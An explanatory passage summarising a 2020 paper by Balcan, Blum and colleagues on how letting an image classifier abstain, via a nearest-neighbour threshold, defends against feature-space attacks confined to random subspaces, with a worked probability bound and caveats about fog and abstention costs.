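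Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, removed the limit on distance because a small change in an image can cause a very large change in its features, the numbers in the network's last hidden layer. In their model, the attacker can move the features of x any distance, but only within a randomly chosen subspace, such as a line in a random direction. They assume that the correct label does not change. They suggest that the model may also describe changes of brightness, contrast or angle that people can see but that do not matter for the task.

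A classifier that must always return a label cannot withstand this attacker. If a flat boundary separates two classes, a line in almost any direction eventually crosses it. Bending the boundary around one class protects that class but exposes the other. Balcan and colleagues proved that every such classifier has at least one class in which almost every member is vulnerable in nearly half of all directions or more.

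The result changes if the classifier may abstain. The paper's classifier finds the training example with the nearest features, returns its label if the distance is less than a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains. To cause an error, the attacker must bring the input's features within τ of an example from another class. Suppose one such example is 10 away from the original features, and τ = 1. A random line through the original features passes within τ of it with a probability of 6.4% in two dimensions, 0.5% in three, and about one in four billion in ten. With 50,000 such examples in ten dimensions, the union bound gives a total probability of at most about 0.001%.

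In general, let r be the distance to the nearest example of another class, m the number of training examples, n the dimension of the feature space and k the dimension of the attacker's subspace. If τ is small enough compared with r, the probability of an error is at most

m × ( cτ / (r √(1 − k/n)) )^(n − k),

where c is a constant. The bound is strong when the attacker controls only a few of many dimensions, and becomes weaker as k approaches n.

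Real corruptions don't necessarily move the features in random directions. Fog, for example, may move them towards classes that often appear in pale photographs. Balcan and colleagues extend their results to directions that are not completely random, but an engineer would still have to show that fog satisfies this weaker condition.

The bound also counts only wrong answers, so a classifier that abstains on every foggy picture has no errors in fog. A smaller τ lowers the probability of an error but makes the classifier abstain more often, including on clean images whose features lie far from every training example. Balcan and colleagues choose this threshold from data to balance errors against abstentions, and report high robust accuracy with little abstention on features trained to place images of the same class close together. Abstaining is more acceptable in a wildlife survey, where a person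 can check the picture, than in a vehicle driving through fog, which must either brake or continue without an answer.
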